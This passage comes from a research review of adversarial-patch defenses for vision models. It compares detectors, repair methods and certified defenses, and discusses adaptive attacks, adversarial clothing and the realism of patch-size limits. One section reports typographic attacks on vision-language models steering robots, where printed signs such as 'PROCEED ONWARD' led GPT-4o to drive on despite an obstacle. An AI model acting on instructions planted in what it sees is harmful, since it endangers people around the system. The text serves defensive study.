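| NAPGuard | 69.8% | 75.8% | 88.7% | 56.7% | 65.1% |

SpaNN's lowest results are 86.13% for object detection and 96.64% for classification. Including attacks that failed to fool the model lowers these minimums to 84.78% and 96.35%. Its computation time doesn't depend on the number of patches.

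Some detectors do better when there are more patches. NAPGuard improves, presumably because it has more chances to find one. On VOC, Themis detects attacks slightly more often in images with two patches than in images with one, even though its recovery rate falls from 15.9% to 5.3%. Themis raises an alarm whenever covering a candidate changes the output, and covering one of two patches may change the output without restoring the correct one.

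The tests are better evidence that SpaNN works regardless of the number of patches than that it works regardless of their size and shape. The multi-patch tests used only square patches, and two or four patches together covered the same area as one. Nobody seems to have tested SpaNN on dozens of scattered pieces.

SpaNN also has to be retrained for each model and dataset, and the attacks used in training affect its accuracy. Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained a version on random curves instead of attacks. Its accuracy for a single patch was still 93.8% on ImageNet, but on VOC, accuracy against the natural-looking patch in the main tests fell from about 85% to 72%.

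### Repairing the image

Saliuitl adds a repair step to nearly the same detection method. If the score indicates an attack, it first repaints only the pixels corresponding to the most active clusters, based on their surroundings, and runs the model again. It then lowers the threshold in steps, repainting a larger area each time. It can repaint several areas of any shape at once.

For classification, Saliuitl stops as soon as the label changes. This could be a weakness with several patches, because removing the strongest one might replace one wrong label with another. Recovery fell only from 88.7% with one patch to 84.4% with four, so this apparently happened rarely in the tests. But the patches tested only had to cause any wrong label, and an attacker could try to design patches that produce a second wrong label when the strongest is removed.

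Saliuitl also stops once the active neurons would require repainting half the image, so it can't fully remove a patch larger than that, although Byrd Victorica and colleagues write that it doesn't assume a bound on the patch size. This limit is far above the usual 2% and would matter for few realistic stickers.

Saliuitl's main advantage on ImageNet is that it loses less than 1% of clean predictions, although NutNet recovers more images with one, two or four patches. On VOC, Saliuitl recovers far more images than the other empirical methods but fewer than the certified defense ObjectSeeker. ObjectSeeker was designed for one patch but recovered 60.3% of images with two, compared with 64.8% with one, probably because both patches were on the same object.

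On INRIA, a smaller set of pedestrian photos, Saliuitl's recovery rate fell from 59.1% with one patch (about 39 of 66 images) to 38.7% with two (about 24 of 62). This drop may be partly chance, since the rate barely fell on VOC, which has about 20 times as many successful attacks.

The comparison with PatchCleanser is less reliable. Byrd Victorica and colleagues report that PatchCleanser lost 57% of clean predictions on ImageNet in the single-patch test. That is hard to reconcile with the clean accuracy of about 84% that Xiang and colleagues measured, even allowing for a different network.

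### Searching around each person

In *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (USENIX Security 2026), Wang, Ni and colleagues argue that methods such as PAD miss small patches because statistics for the whole image obscure them. Their defense, APEX, therefore first crops the areas where the object detector finds a person with as little as 10% confidence, then searches each crop separately.

APEX builds two heat maps of each crop. For the first, it blurs the image and measures how well each small block predicts its neighbors, a relationship that a patch tends to break. The second marks abrupt edges. APEX combines the two maps, keeps the highest 15% of values, and uses SAM to divide the crop into segments. If more than 70% of a segment lies in the area kept, APEX treats the segment as a patch and repaints it.

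These settings imply a maximum patch size, although Wang and colleagues say the method needs no prior knowledge of a patch's size, shape or number. If the marked area is 15% of the crop and has to cover more than 70% of each selected segment, the selected segments can't total more than about 21% of the crop. APEX enlarges the selected area slightly before repainting it, but a patch covering a third of the crop would remain partly visible. APEX also sets a minimum by ignoring crops smaller than 16×16 pixels, and a patch far from any person may not be in a crop.

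In their tests, APEX located more patches than the earlier methods. It found 78.6% of the patches from the T-SEA attack, compared with 60.4% for PAD, 39.5% for Jedi and 28.5% for Segment and Complete. A patch counted as found if the overlap between the true and predicted areas was more than half of their combined area.

This criterion penalizes a defense that covers too much. If shape completion covers a 60×60 patch with a 90×90 area, this stops the attack, but the overlap is only 44%. This may be why Segment and Complete restored YOLOv3's average precision against T-SEA to 71.4%, compared with Jedi's 47.5%, even though it found fewer patches. By the same average-precision measure, APEX and PAD were almost equal, at 82.3% and 81.8%.

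Wang and colleagues report that APEX located far more irregular patches than the other methods, and that Segment and Complete failed on them completely. The test used three flower-like patches from an attack that produces natural-looking content. Segment and Complete found only 1.4% of all patches from this attack, and Jedi found 5.7%, so the test can't separate the effect of an irregular outline from that of unfamiliar content. A fair test would compare the same texture in a square and in an irregular outline of equal area.

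One of the failures that Wang and colleagues describe depends on shape, since APEX may segment a patch incorrectly if the patch resembles part of a human body. APEX is also slow, taking about 7 to 9 seconds per image on one graphics card.

### Failures within the limits

The losses in Byrd Victorica and colleagues' tests with two and four patches come from breaking a limit built into the detectors. They optimized those patches against the classifier, not the detectors, and kept the total area constant. But most of these detectors can also fail against a single square patch of the expected size if the attacker adjusts its content.

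Liu and colleagues measured this by adding the parts of their defense one at a time. The table gives average precision against attacks that used a 100×100 square patch and were designed with the defense taken into account. xView is a benchmark of overhead images.

| Defense | COCO | xView |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 5.3% |
| Segmenter trained on ready-made patches | 18.7% | 11.1% |
| Also trained on patches that fool the segmenter | 40.5% | 15.4% |
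| Shape completion added | 44.0% | 22.1% |

On COCO, the first segmenter was almost useless even though the patches matched those it was trained on in shape, size and number. Training against attacks on the segmenter produced most of the improvement, and assuming that patches are square added only 3.5 percentage points. On xView, that assumption helped more than the additional training.

Unfamiliar content can also defeat a patch detector without any tuning. Wang and colleagues had people wear a printed 28×28 cm square patch and filmed them from 1 and 3 meters away. Across five object detectors and both distances, the attack succeeded 19% to 30% of the time. Segment and Complete didn't change any of the ten success rates, while Jedi and APEX both reduced them to below 5%. Segment and Complete's failure might be due to the patch's texture, the printing or the patch's size in the image, but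 not its outline, since the patch was square.

To test SpaNN, Byrd Victorica and colleagues optimized patches both to hide people and to lower SpaNN's detection score. They made five patches for each of seven weightings of the two goals. Patches that often escaped detection were much worse at hiding people. The same patches lowered the detection rates of Themis and Jedi, although they were optimized without information about either. Saliuitl's adaptive test gave similar results.

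These tests suggest that evading SpaNN is difficult, but a stronger attack might do better. Thresholding and clustering neurons don't produce useful gradients by themselves, so a gradient-based attack may miss patches that another search would find.

APEX's adaptive tests have a different weakness. Wang and colleagues tried to make the patch blend in by matching the average and spread of its colors to the surrounding area. But APEX detects patches by a broken statistical relationship between neighboring blocks, which matching colors doesn't necessarily restore. An attack designed to preserve that relationship would be a harder test.

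Liu and colleagues combined their adaptive attack with other patch shapes, but the adaptive tests of SpaNN and Saliuitl used only single square patches. A real attacker could optimize several patches to avoid detection, so the published results for two and four patches probably overstate how well these defenses would work against such an attack.

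## Clothing, natural-looking patches and written signs

A certificate doesn't depend on a patch's content, so it also covers a semantic patch, whose content means something to people, as long as the patch stays within the assumed limits. But a detector that learned to recognize noisy textures may find a large noisy patch and miss a small picture of a dog. Attackers can vary size and appearance separately, and getting past a defense by changing one is little evidence that changing the other would work.

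### Clothes that cover the body

Clothes can cover about as much of a person as a body-sized board, which few people could carry without attracting attention. The experiments in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* began with the enlarged patches that defeated FNC. FNC kept average precision above 53% against every patch tested at the original size, compared with 37% for the undefended detector. For a person three times as tall as wide, the largest patch covered about 30% of the bounding box, up from 13% at the original size.

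Enlarged patches defeated FNC only when the researchers had optimized them against it. Other patches left average precision above 60% even when enlarged. FNC was the only defense in this test, although the paper's abstract refers to "defense methods".

The researchers optimized the clothing pattern on a 3D model of a person, viewed from many angles against several hundred backgrounds. They shifted the pattern slightly throughout, because fabric never sits exactly as planned. They tuned it against three versions of the detector Faster R-CNN: one undefended, one with FNC, and one with adversarial training on faint whole-image changes. They then had the fabric made into a shirt and trousers and filmed two actors turning in a circle. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the person, both for these clothes and for an earlier set tuned only against the undefended detector.

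| Defense | Clothes tuned without defenses | Clothes tuned against three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| UDF | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| Local gradients smoothing | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| APE | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| Segment and Complete | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| FNC | 95.3% | 98.4% |

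The second set of clothes also worked against seven defenses that were not used to design it. NAPGuard and Segment and Complete apparently had no effect, since the detector's figures were the same with and without them for every set of clothes. In digital tests, however, Segment and Complete lowered average precision from 88.5% to 48.5% when the clothes had random, harmless patterns, presumably by covering the patterns.

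Adversarial training did best, though its training images contained no patches. It stopped nearly all attacks from clothes designed without it in mind, but a third set, tuned against it alone, succeeded 76.6% of the time. From the front, the jointly tuned clothes succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defense. They did worse from the side, where less of the pattern is visible.

These results are about coverage. The researchers write that natural-looking textures were "not a concern", and they dropped the part of an earlier method that produces camouflage. Other work tries to combine coverage with an ordinary appearance. *AdvTiles* (2026), for example, assembles a camouflage print from learned tiles.

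None of the nine defenses was certified. If a masking defense's set of possible patch regions included a shirt and trousers, masking them would leave little more than the head and hands for recognizing a person.

### A defense designed for clothes

Several of the same researchers later built ASD, a defense against both adversarial patches and adversarial clothes. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) use wavelets to measure how strongly brightness varies between neighboring pixels, then between neighboring blocks of two and four pixels. ASD blurs areas where the variation is large and passes the image to an adversarially trained detector. The table gives average precision on people under digital attacks designed against each defense, with the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN as the detector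 in all four rows.

| Added defense | Patch on a board | Patch on a T-shirt | All-over print | Camouflage clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 9.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| NAPGuard | 82.1% | 36.8% | 27.6% | 41.3% |
| Local gradients smoothing | 63.3% | 35.4% | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| ASD | 88.0% | 62.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |

NAPGuard helps a great deal against the patch on a board but hardly at all against adversarial clothes. ASD has the best result in every column, but its average precision against camouflage is far below the 96% it achieves on clean images.

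The theoretical argument for ASD has a gap. Zhang and colleagues claim that an attacker who avoids large wavelet values can make only faint changes, which adversarial training handles. They prove that if no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the wavelet values at level $i$ change by at most $2^i\varepsilon$. But their claim depends on the converse, which is false. Dyeing a whole shirt another flat color changes every pixel a lot but adds no variation inside the shirt. ASD's three levels only compare areas within blocks of 8×8 pixels, so it should have trouble with large, smooth areas of color. Of the tested attacks, camouflage is the closest to this, and it did the most damage.

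Zhang and colleagues also ran the detectors on existing videos of people in adversarial clothes. On the two kinds of clothes, the undefended detector had an average precision of 0.2% and 5.9%. Adversarial training alone raised this to 99% and 100%, and adding ASD gave 100% on both. Those clothes were made to fool undefended detectors. Like the 5.5% success rate in the earlier study, these results indicate that clothes are much less of a threat if the attacker doesn't know which defense to expect.

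*PBCAT* (2025) instead trains the detector on images that combine small patches with faint changes to the whole image, so that it also resists textures absent from its training. This improved detection accuracy by 29.7% over earlier defenses under one recent attack.

### Patches that look like pictures

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests 11 defenses against 13 attacks on 11 detectors. Its dataset has 94,000 images with 94 types of patches. Two of the attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, use image generators to make natural-looking patches, while T-SEA produces a conspicuous abstract pattern. The table shows how many percentage points of average precision each defense restored, and how well the area it marked overlapped the real patch.

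| Defense | Restored, T-SEA | Restored, GNAP | Restored, DM-NAP | Overlap, T-SEA | Overlap, GNAP | Overlap, DM-NAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 21% | 0.1% | 1% |
| NAPGuard | 42.6 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 77% | 11% | 35% |
| PAD | 37.0 | 9.7 | 13.4 | 24% | 25% | 19% |
| NutNet | 31.5 | 7.0 | 10.1 | 18% | 39% | 13% |

In these tests, making a patch look natural made the attack much weaker, so natural-looking patches were less dangerous than the first three columns suggest. Without any defense, average precision was 73% under GNAP and 71% under DM-NAP, compared with 37% under T-SEA, so there was much less to restore. With PAD, the detectors reached 83% and 85% against the natural-looking patches and 74% against T-SEA.

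The overlap figures are better evidence that appearance matters. NAPGuard and Segment and Complete, which are trained on example patches, locate natural-looking patches much less accurately than other patches. PAD and NutNet, which aren't trained on patches, show no consistent difference between the two kinds.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that natural-looking patches are difficult for defenses because their distribution differs from that of the patches the defenses were developed for. A common explanation had been that natural-looking patches contain less high-frequency content, or fine, sharp detail, but the researchers found little difference in frequency between natural-looking and conspicuous patches. They then used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images by the features that a recognition network extracts from them. By this measure, conspicuous patches from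 different attacks were similar to one another, while natural-looking patches were further away.

The results of retraining three defenses on the new dataset fit this explanation. NAPGuard's average precision rose from 79% to 85% against GNAP and from 71% to 86% against DM-NAP. But Segment and Complete improved more against T-SEA (from 52% to 72%) than against either natural-looking attack, so part of the benefit may come from more training data. A cleaner test would change a patch's appearance while keeping its frequencies fixed.

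Training on more patches also doesn't reliably help detectors against new ones. Against an attack left out of the training data, retraining raised Segment and Complete's score from 4% to 71%, but raised that of Ad-YOLO, another patch detector, only from 18% to 22%.

The benchmark also shows that locating patches more accurately does not always mean protecting the detector better. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. Defenses located larger patches more accurately but protected the detector less well against them. In tests with printed patches, PAD did worse than many other defenses because it tended to mistake people for patches.

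Zheng and colleagues also compared these methods with the certified defense ObjectSeeker. Against one T-SEA patch, with YOLOv3 as the detector, ObjectSeeker reached an average precision of 69%, and NutNet and PAD each reached about 87%. The patches were not designed to fool any of these defenses, which favors empirical defenses such as NutNet and PAD. Zheng and colleagues left attacks printed on clothes or cars for future work.

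### Patches that people can hardly see

A patch can also avoid looking like anything. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, hide a patch in the existing image by choosing its position carefully and limiting visible changes. For each possible position, they add up

$$G = \sum_{\text{pixels in the patch}} \frac{J}{S}$$

where $J$ is a pixel area's influence on the correct label and $S$ is how easily people would notice a change there. $S$ is low in busy textures and high in smooth areas. The attack picks the position with the largest $G$, starts from the original pixels and alters their brightness while roughly preserving their color. A penalty discourages changes where people would notice them.

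On ImageNet, the attack made a ResNet-50 classify 99.5% of images as "toaster". In a study, 28 participants picked out the altered image only 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for an attack that limited how much each pixel could change. All the participants had a background in machine learning, and most were familiar with adversarial examples.

Dutta and Zhang then ran the finished images through six defenses. The table shows the share of images still classified as "toaster" for their attack and for the conspicuous patch of Brown and colleagues.

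| Defense | Brown and colleagues' patch | IAP |
|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 46.8% | 78.6% |
| Jujutsu | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Segment and Complete | 2.7% | 100% |
| Digital watermarking | 1.4% | 89.8% |
| DIFFender | 35.5% | 99.8% |
| DiffPAD | 33.2% | 98.6% |

The attack needed no information about the defenses. All six first look for something that stands out, and these patches don't.

The patches are large, however, at 84×84 pixels. This is 14% of the image, seven times the usual 2%. Smaller patches were less effective and easier to see, since the attacker had to get the same effect from fewer pixels. Dutta and Zhang didn't test a certified defense. PatchCleanser's certificates for 112×112-pixel patches would hold whether or not the patch was visible, but only about a fifth of ImageNet images have such a certificate.

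Printed versions succeeded 70% of the time. But each patch is made for a particular photograph, so on a real object it would probably stop blending in when the light or camera angle changed.

### Written words

Ordinary writing can mislead models that connect images with language. *QuISE* (2026) traces this to 2021 work by Goh and colleagues, in which CLIP, a model that matches images with text, identified an object by a misleading label instead of its appearance. *SCAM* (2025) includes a dataset of photos showing objects beside misleading handwritten words, and photos of the same scenes without the words. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, these words reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%.

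Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, put printed signs in front of robots controlled by such models. Their method searches for effective wording and then adjusts the sign's appearance, using only the model's answers. In one test, a robot vehicle needed to stop because another vehicle blocked its path. GPT-4o chose to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the other vehicle and 93% with a sign at the side. For the open model InternVL, the figures were 17%, 54% and 42%. GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned the risk of a collision, then cited the words "PROCEED ONWARD" as evidence that moving forward was safe.

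In simulated drone landings with GPT-4o, a sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. Attacks using signs with an optimized appearance but poorly chosen words succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 26% for well-chosen words in plain colors. Optimizing both raised the success rate to 73%. A defense that looks for strange textures would have little to detect on a plain sign.

Burbano and colleagues didn't test any patch defenses, and they mention provable ones only as future work. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested text filters and image compression against misleading instructions, but no patch defenses. They claim certified robustness for their own system, but only against faint noise, so the guarantee doesn't cover a readable sign.

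A masking defense could in principle work here if the model chooses from a short list of commands. The sign would have to fit the patch limits the defense assumes, and a line of text may not fit even when its area is small enough. For example, an 80×12-pixel line has a smaller area than a 32×32 square but doesn't fit inside one. The masks would also hide genuine signs. If a "Road Closed" sign is the only indication that a road is closed, the model can't give the right answer when a mask covers the sign, so the defense can't certify the image.

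### When the added object changes the answer

A recovery certificate requires the original label to remain correct whatever the attacker puts in the patch region. That is reasonable for a small sticker beside a dog, but not for a patch that can turn the image into an ordinary picture of something else, because a defense certified for the original image would have to mislabel the new one. The joined dog and cat photographs led to a similar conflict when the attacker could replace half the image.

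A very small patch can remove the evidence for the right answer. Changing one digit turns a 30 km/h sign into an 80 km/h sign, and anyone who sees only the altered image should read it as 80, even though the limit on that road may still be 30. A maximum patch size therefore helps only if enough evidence for the right answer remains outside the patch.

A large patch doesn't always create this problem. A detector that misses a person in adversarial clothes has clearly made a mistake, even though the pattern covers most of the body. If the person stood behind a board that hid them completely, it would be unclear what the detector should report. Likewise, a classifier is wrong to answer "toaster" for a banana beside a small abstract sticker. That answer is less clearly wrong when a realistic picture of a toaster fills half the image and the classifier may give only one label.

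In one of Burbano and colleagues' tests, the robot clearly makes an error if it doesn't stop, whatever the sign says, because the obstacle is in plain view. In another, a drone looks for a police car from Santa Cruz, and the attacker writes "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car. The model accepts it as a police car, as many people probably would. This is an error if the question is about the car's owner, but not if it is about the markings, so the success rates for the two tests don't measure the same kind of failure.

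Chang and colleagues classify written instructions by their consequences. The words "TURN RIGHT" are helpful if they guide a car around a roadblock and misleading if they send it off a cliff. When GPT-4o edited images, a filter that removed all embedded instructions reduced the success of misleading ones to zero, but the system then ignored every helpful one too. GPT-5 resisted the misleading instructions without any filter, but it followed only 3.7% of the helpful ones. Tests with only malicious signs would have missed both failures and made GPT-5 look almost perfectly robust.

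Chang and colleagues' own defense calls the model three times, to transcribe any writing, to judge whether to follow it, and to plan the action. Across seven ways of phrasing the instructions, GPT-4o followed at most 5.3% of the misleading ones and at least 80.7% of the helpful ones. This is a large improvement over filtering, but the test was fairly easy in one respect, because the wording often distinguished the two kinds of text. The misleading texts asked for unsafe or unrelated edits, while the helpful ones were copyright notices and requests not to edit the image. Wording would not help a model detect a false "Road Closed" sign, which can read exactly like a real one.

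Other defenses against written attacks have the same problem. *Dyslexify* (2025) switches off the parts of CLIP that transmit written information. This improved accuracy by up to 22% on images with misleading text and lowered it by less than 1% on ordinary images, but it only suits tasks where the model doesn't need to read. *QuISE* edits content that is irrelevant to the user's question, but a false road sign is relevant when the question is where to drive.

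Checking who put up a sign would settle some of these cases. Burbano and colleagues point out that this requires a known group of trusted people, as in a household with a smart speaker. But on a public street, a car may have to obey a stranger holding up a sign to direct traffic.

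## What a guarantee is worth when the attacker exceeds the limit

Defenses state the maximum patch size in pixels, but attackers print stickers in centimeters. If a camera has a focal length of $f$ pixels, a flat object of width $L$ facing it from a distance $d$ spans about

$$p = \frac{fL}{d}$$

pixels. With $f = 1000$, a 10 cm sticker spans 10 pixels at 10 meters and 50 pixels at 2 meters. It passes the common 32-pixel limit at about 3.1 meters. If the classifier looks at a fixed 224-pixel window of the camera image, an approaching car will break the limit without any further effort from the attacker.

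A traffic-sign system may instead find the sign, crop the image to it and resize the crop to 224×224 pixels. The sticker's size in pixels then depends on its size relative to the sign, not on the distance to the camera. On a sign 75 cm wide, the 10 cm sticker spans 224 × 10/75, or about 30 pixels. The 32-pixel limit now corresponds to a sticker 10.7 cm wide, which someone could at least measure. But an attacker could use a sheet of A4 paper, which would span about 63×89 pixels.

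Even the 10 cm sticker may exceed the limit. Another model usually chooses the crop, and if the sticker makes that model crop to a 60 cm section of the sign, the sticker grows to 37 pixels. Resizing also spreads the sticker's influence. At 10 meters, the sign spans only 75 camera pixels, so resizing enlarges it threefold. With bilinear resizing, each new pixel blends the nearest camera pixels, so the sticker affects a stretch of about 33 to 36 new pixels. Masks planned for exactly 32 pixels would not be guaranteed to cover that whole stretch.

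Shrinking the whole camera frame has the opposite problem. If 1,920 columns become 224, the sticker reaches 32 pixels only at about 36 cm, but the sign is 9 pixels wide at 10 meters, too small to read. So whether a pixel limit corresponds to anything a defender can enforce depends on how the system crops and resizes images.

### What may remain beyond the limit

A defense built for 32-pixel patches could still have some value against attackers who use larger ones, for three reasons. Its theorem still holds for patches of up to 32 pixels. The defended model may also resist somewhat larger patches, although nobody has proved this. And the limit may force attackers to use patches that are bigger, more expensive or easier to notice.

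The theorem doesn't apply to any patch outside the region set. Voting defenses can recompute the certificate for a larger patch, and *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* makes this more informative by certifying that the true label stays among the top $k$ labels. In that paper's example, one image has a certificate for the top label against a 16-pixel patch. The paper's method guarantees only that the true label is in the top four against a 48-pixel patch and in the top eleven against an 80-pixel patch.

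Such a guarantee can hold even when the attacker controls most of the votes. A 96-pixel patch touches 114 of the 224 column bands if each band is 19 pixels wide. Suppose every band votes for the right label on the clean image. The attacker can switch those 114 votes to one rival, which then beats the right label's remaining 110. But raising two rivals to 110 votes each would take 220 votes, so the right label must stay in the top two. That would be much more useful in a system that shows a person several candidates than in a car that has to act on one.

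### HiCert and attacks on certified detectors

The best way to test whether a defense resists larger patches is to attack it with them. In the HiCert paper, published in December 2025, Zhou and colleagues ran what they describe as the first real patch attack on certified detectors, using patches of different sizes.

HiCert extends the simplest kind of certified detection, which certifies a clean image only if every masked copy gets the true label. HiCert also certifies an image if some copies get wrong labels, as long as the model's confidence in each wrong label is below a threshold $\tau$. In return, it has to raise an alarm in more cases, namely whenever

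$$F(\hat{x}_m) \neq F(\hat{x}) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathrm{conf}(\hat{x}_m) < \tau \quad \text{for some mask } m$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the input with mask $m$ applied.

If the clean image gets the true label under the mask that hides the patch, the resulting disagreement triggers the alarm, as in the simple method. If it gets a wrong label under that mask, the model's confidence is below $\tau$ and the attacker can't raise it, so the alarm is triggered even if the attacker has chosen that same wrong label.

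HiCert is the simple method when $\tau = 0$, and at $\tau = 1$ it would certify every image but also raise an alarm on every input. The table shows results on ImageNet for a 32-pixel patch. False alarms are the share of correctly classified clean images that trigger an alarm.

| Method | Certified accuracy | False alarms | Certified and no alarm on the clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
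| HiCert, $\tau = 0.5$ | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, $\tau = 0.8$ | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, $\tau = 0.9$ | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

The undefended model's accuracy was 82.5%, so HiCert certifies nearly every image the model gets right. But at $\tau = 0.8$ it also raises an alarm on almost half of those images even without an attack. McCoyd and colleagues use a stricter definition that excludes clean images that trigger an alarm. Under that definition, the last column would be the certified accuracy, and the simple method would be the best of the four. Zhou and colleagues accept the extra alarms because they have safety-critical systems in mind, where someone can check the flagged inputs.

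The attack optimized patches of 32, 64 and 96 pixels on 500 images from each of three datasets, using 80 random starts per image and 150 steps per start. A defense failed on an image if any harmful version got through without an alarm. HiCert succeeded on more than 80% of images for every dataset and patch size. In one ImageNet comparison with $\tau = 0.8$, it succeeded on 94%, compared with 67.2% for simple agreement.

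These results aren't evidence about patches beyond the limit, even though they include larger patches. Zhou and colleagues generated a separate mask set for each patch size, so the 96-pixel patches apparently faced masks designed for 96 pixels. An informative test would keep the 32-pixel masks and attack them with the 64- and 96-pixel patches. The attacker should also know about the masks, but here the attack targeted only the underlying classifier.

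The experiment does offer indirect evidence about what happens without a certificate, since uncertified images were far more vulnerable on ImageNet than among the traffic signs. But those images had no certificate because the classifier couldn't handle the masks, and a patch too big for the masks could behave differently.

### Some attacks that did exceed the limit

In a control attack from the DorPatch study, He and colleagues used a single compact patch covering 12% of the image against PatchCleanser with masks for a 3% square. PatchCleanser still classified 76% of images correctly. A 12% square would be about 78 pixels wide and the masks are 69 pixels wide, so no mask could have covered it completely. The defended model therefore resists larger patches, at least when they are placed randomly and the attacker ignores the defense.

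Almost none of that resistance held against the scattered patches, which, unlike the compact ones, were also optimized to work under masking. It's therefore unclear how a compact 12% patch optimized the same way would do, but accuracy probably wouldn't stay near 76%.

Similarly, in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, enlarged patches defeated the empirical defense FNC only when the researchers had tuned them against it.

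A defender can therefore expect some protection from accidental or unsophisticated violations of the limit, such as a copied patch that happens to be too large, but has little reason to expect any against an attacker who has studied the defense.

### Does the limit make attacks harder?

Larger patches might still be a burden for the attacker, but no published study seems to have measured how much more effort or expense a patch beyond the limit requires, or how much more often people notice it. The existing evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that patch area is a poor measure of both the attacker's burden and how noticeable the patch is.

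On the 75 cm sign, going from 32 to 96 pixels means replacing an 11 cm sticker with a 32 cm one. The larger sticker costs barely more to print, and the half hour it takes to prepare a scattered patch would hardly deter an attacker. Larger patches may even be harder to see, as Dutta and Zhang's camouflaged patches were.

Software finds larger patches more easily, so a defender could try combining a certified defense for small patches with a patch detector for large ones. But in Zheng and colleagues' tests, finding a patch didn't always protect the model. Whether each defense would stop the attacks the other misses is an open question, particularly for natural-looking or scattered patches.

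The attacker can also attack without a patch. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. If knocking the sign over is already the easiest attack, making patch attacks harder does not stop this attacker.

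An attacker may still have reasons to use a sticker rather than remove the sign. A missing sign attracts attention and someone will probably replace it, while a small sticker could stay up for months. Gilmer and colleagues grant that an attacker may benefit from deniability or from a longer time before anyone notices. If a car has a map that shows the stop sign, a missing sign is also easier for it to handle than one that reads "speed limit 80".

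The argument that a limit makes attacks harder is more convincing where somebody is watching. Gilmer and colleagues describe a restricted area where cameras look for banned people and guards make sure that everyone's face is visible. A small sticker on the cheek might get past the guards, but a sheet of paper over the face would not. The guards therefore enforce a limit on patch size, and a certificate covering patches up to that size would protect against the attacks that remain. The defender would still have to find out what the guards notice, and the four patches of invisible infrared ink in Xie and colleagues' attack would get past them at any size.

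### The dispute over unrealistic limits

Gilmer and colleagues' criticism goes beyond stop signs. They found more than fifty papers on defenses against small changes to whole images that use essentially the same rules. The attacker receives a random image from the test distribution and may change it by at most $\varepsilon$ in some norm. They argue that these rules are mostly "abstract, toy games" that no real attacker has to follow.

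Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by the kind of input they need. Some need an input that people can't tell apart from the original, while others only need to preserve its content, as when someone streams a pirated boxing match. Some need an input that doesn't look suspicious, and spammers need one that delivers their message. The rest can submit anything. The first case is closest to the standard rules, but Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a real system where the attacker's input had to be indistinguishable from a given image.

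They also showed that simple changes outside the assumed limit can defeat a defense. The best defense at the time for handwritten digits had withstood many attacks within its $\varepsilon$, but its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered only the background pixels and left the digit clearly readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, taking a median of six tries to cause an error without any access to the model's weights.

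Part of the criticism doesn't apply to patch defenses, because they don't assume that the attacker cares about being noticed. Gilmer and colleagues cite the adversarial patch as an example of an attack that ignores the standard rules. But a maximum area of 2% has the same problem as a maximum $\varepsilon$, because none of the attackers in their classification has a goal that limits the area of the change.

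Their "test set attack" is another useful check. The attacker alters nothing and waits for an ordinary image that the model gets wrong, so a defense that lowers clean accuracy makes this attack easier. PatchCleanser raises the error rate only slightly. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, it got 16.1% of clean ImageNet images wrong when configured for a 2% patch, compared with 15.2% for the same kind of network without a defense. Salman and colleagues' voting defense got 30.7% wrong with its narrower bands.

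The more recent position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* is mainly about certificates for small changes to whole images, but two of its arguments also apply to patches. One is that researchers often treat the size of a certificate as a measure of how much effort an attack takes, which fails if the attacker can switch to a different kind of change. A certificate against all changes with a Euclidean length below $r$ covers an equal change to every value of a 224×224 color image only if each value moves by less than about $r/388$. A certificate against a 32×32-pixel square is similarly weak against a thin line with the same number of pixels.

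The other argument is that people who hear that a model has a "guarantee" may see no need for other precautions, which results in "security theater". The paper answers the objection that some protection is better than none by arguing that a false sense of security can cancel out the benefit. This seems plausible, but the paper doesn't provide evidence that certificates have had this effect on anyone, and few deployed systems seem to use them. The argument is more useful as a warning about how to describe certificates than as a reason not to have them.

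Proponents of the standard patch setting can reply that nothing can be proved without a stated limit. A limit also makes results comparable and gives researchers something to widen later. *PatchDEMUX*, following PatchCleanser, calls the estimated patch size a "security parameter" that sets the threat level, while the number of masks sets the computing budget. Users of cryptography similarly choose a key length, and a longer key requires more computation but protects against stronger attackers. However, exceeding a 32-pixel patch limit takes far less effort than getting around a long key, because the attacker only has to print a larger patch.

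Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's coauthors, helped introduce small whole-image changes as a toy problem, hoping that solutions would generalize. According to the paper, the solutions mostly haven't generalized, because the best ones optimize the chosen measure directly. Goodfellow still defends such work as basic research that could later matter for security.

Patch defenses have a better but mixed record here. PatchCleanser's proof carried over to rectangles and pairs of patches. With a model pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, HiCert kept over 90% of its ImageNet certified accuracy when the assumed patch grew from 16 to 112 pixels, half the width of the image, compared with 65.6% for simple agreement. On CIFAR-100 with a vision transformer, HiCert kept only 62.7%, so the result depends on the model and the data.

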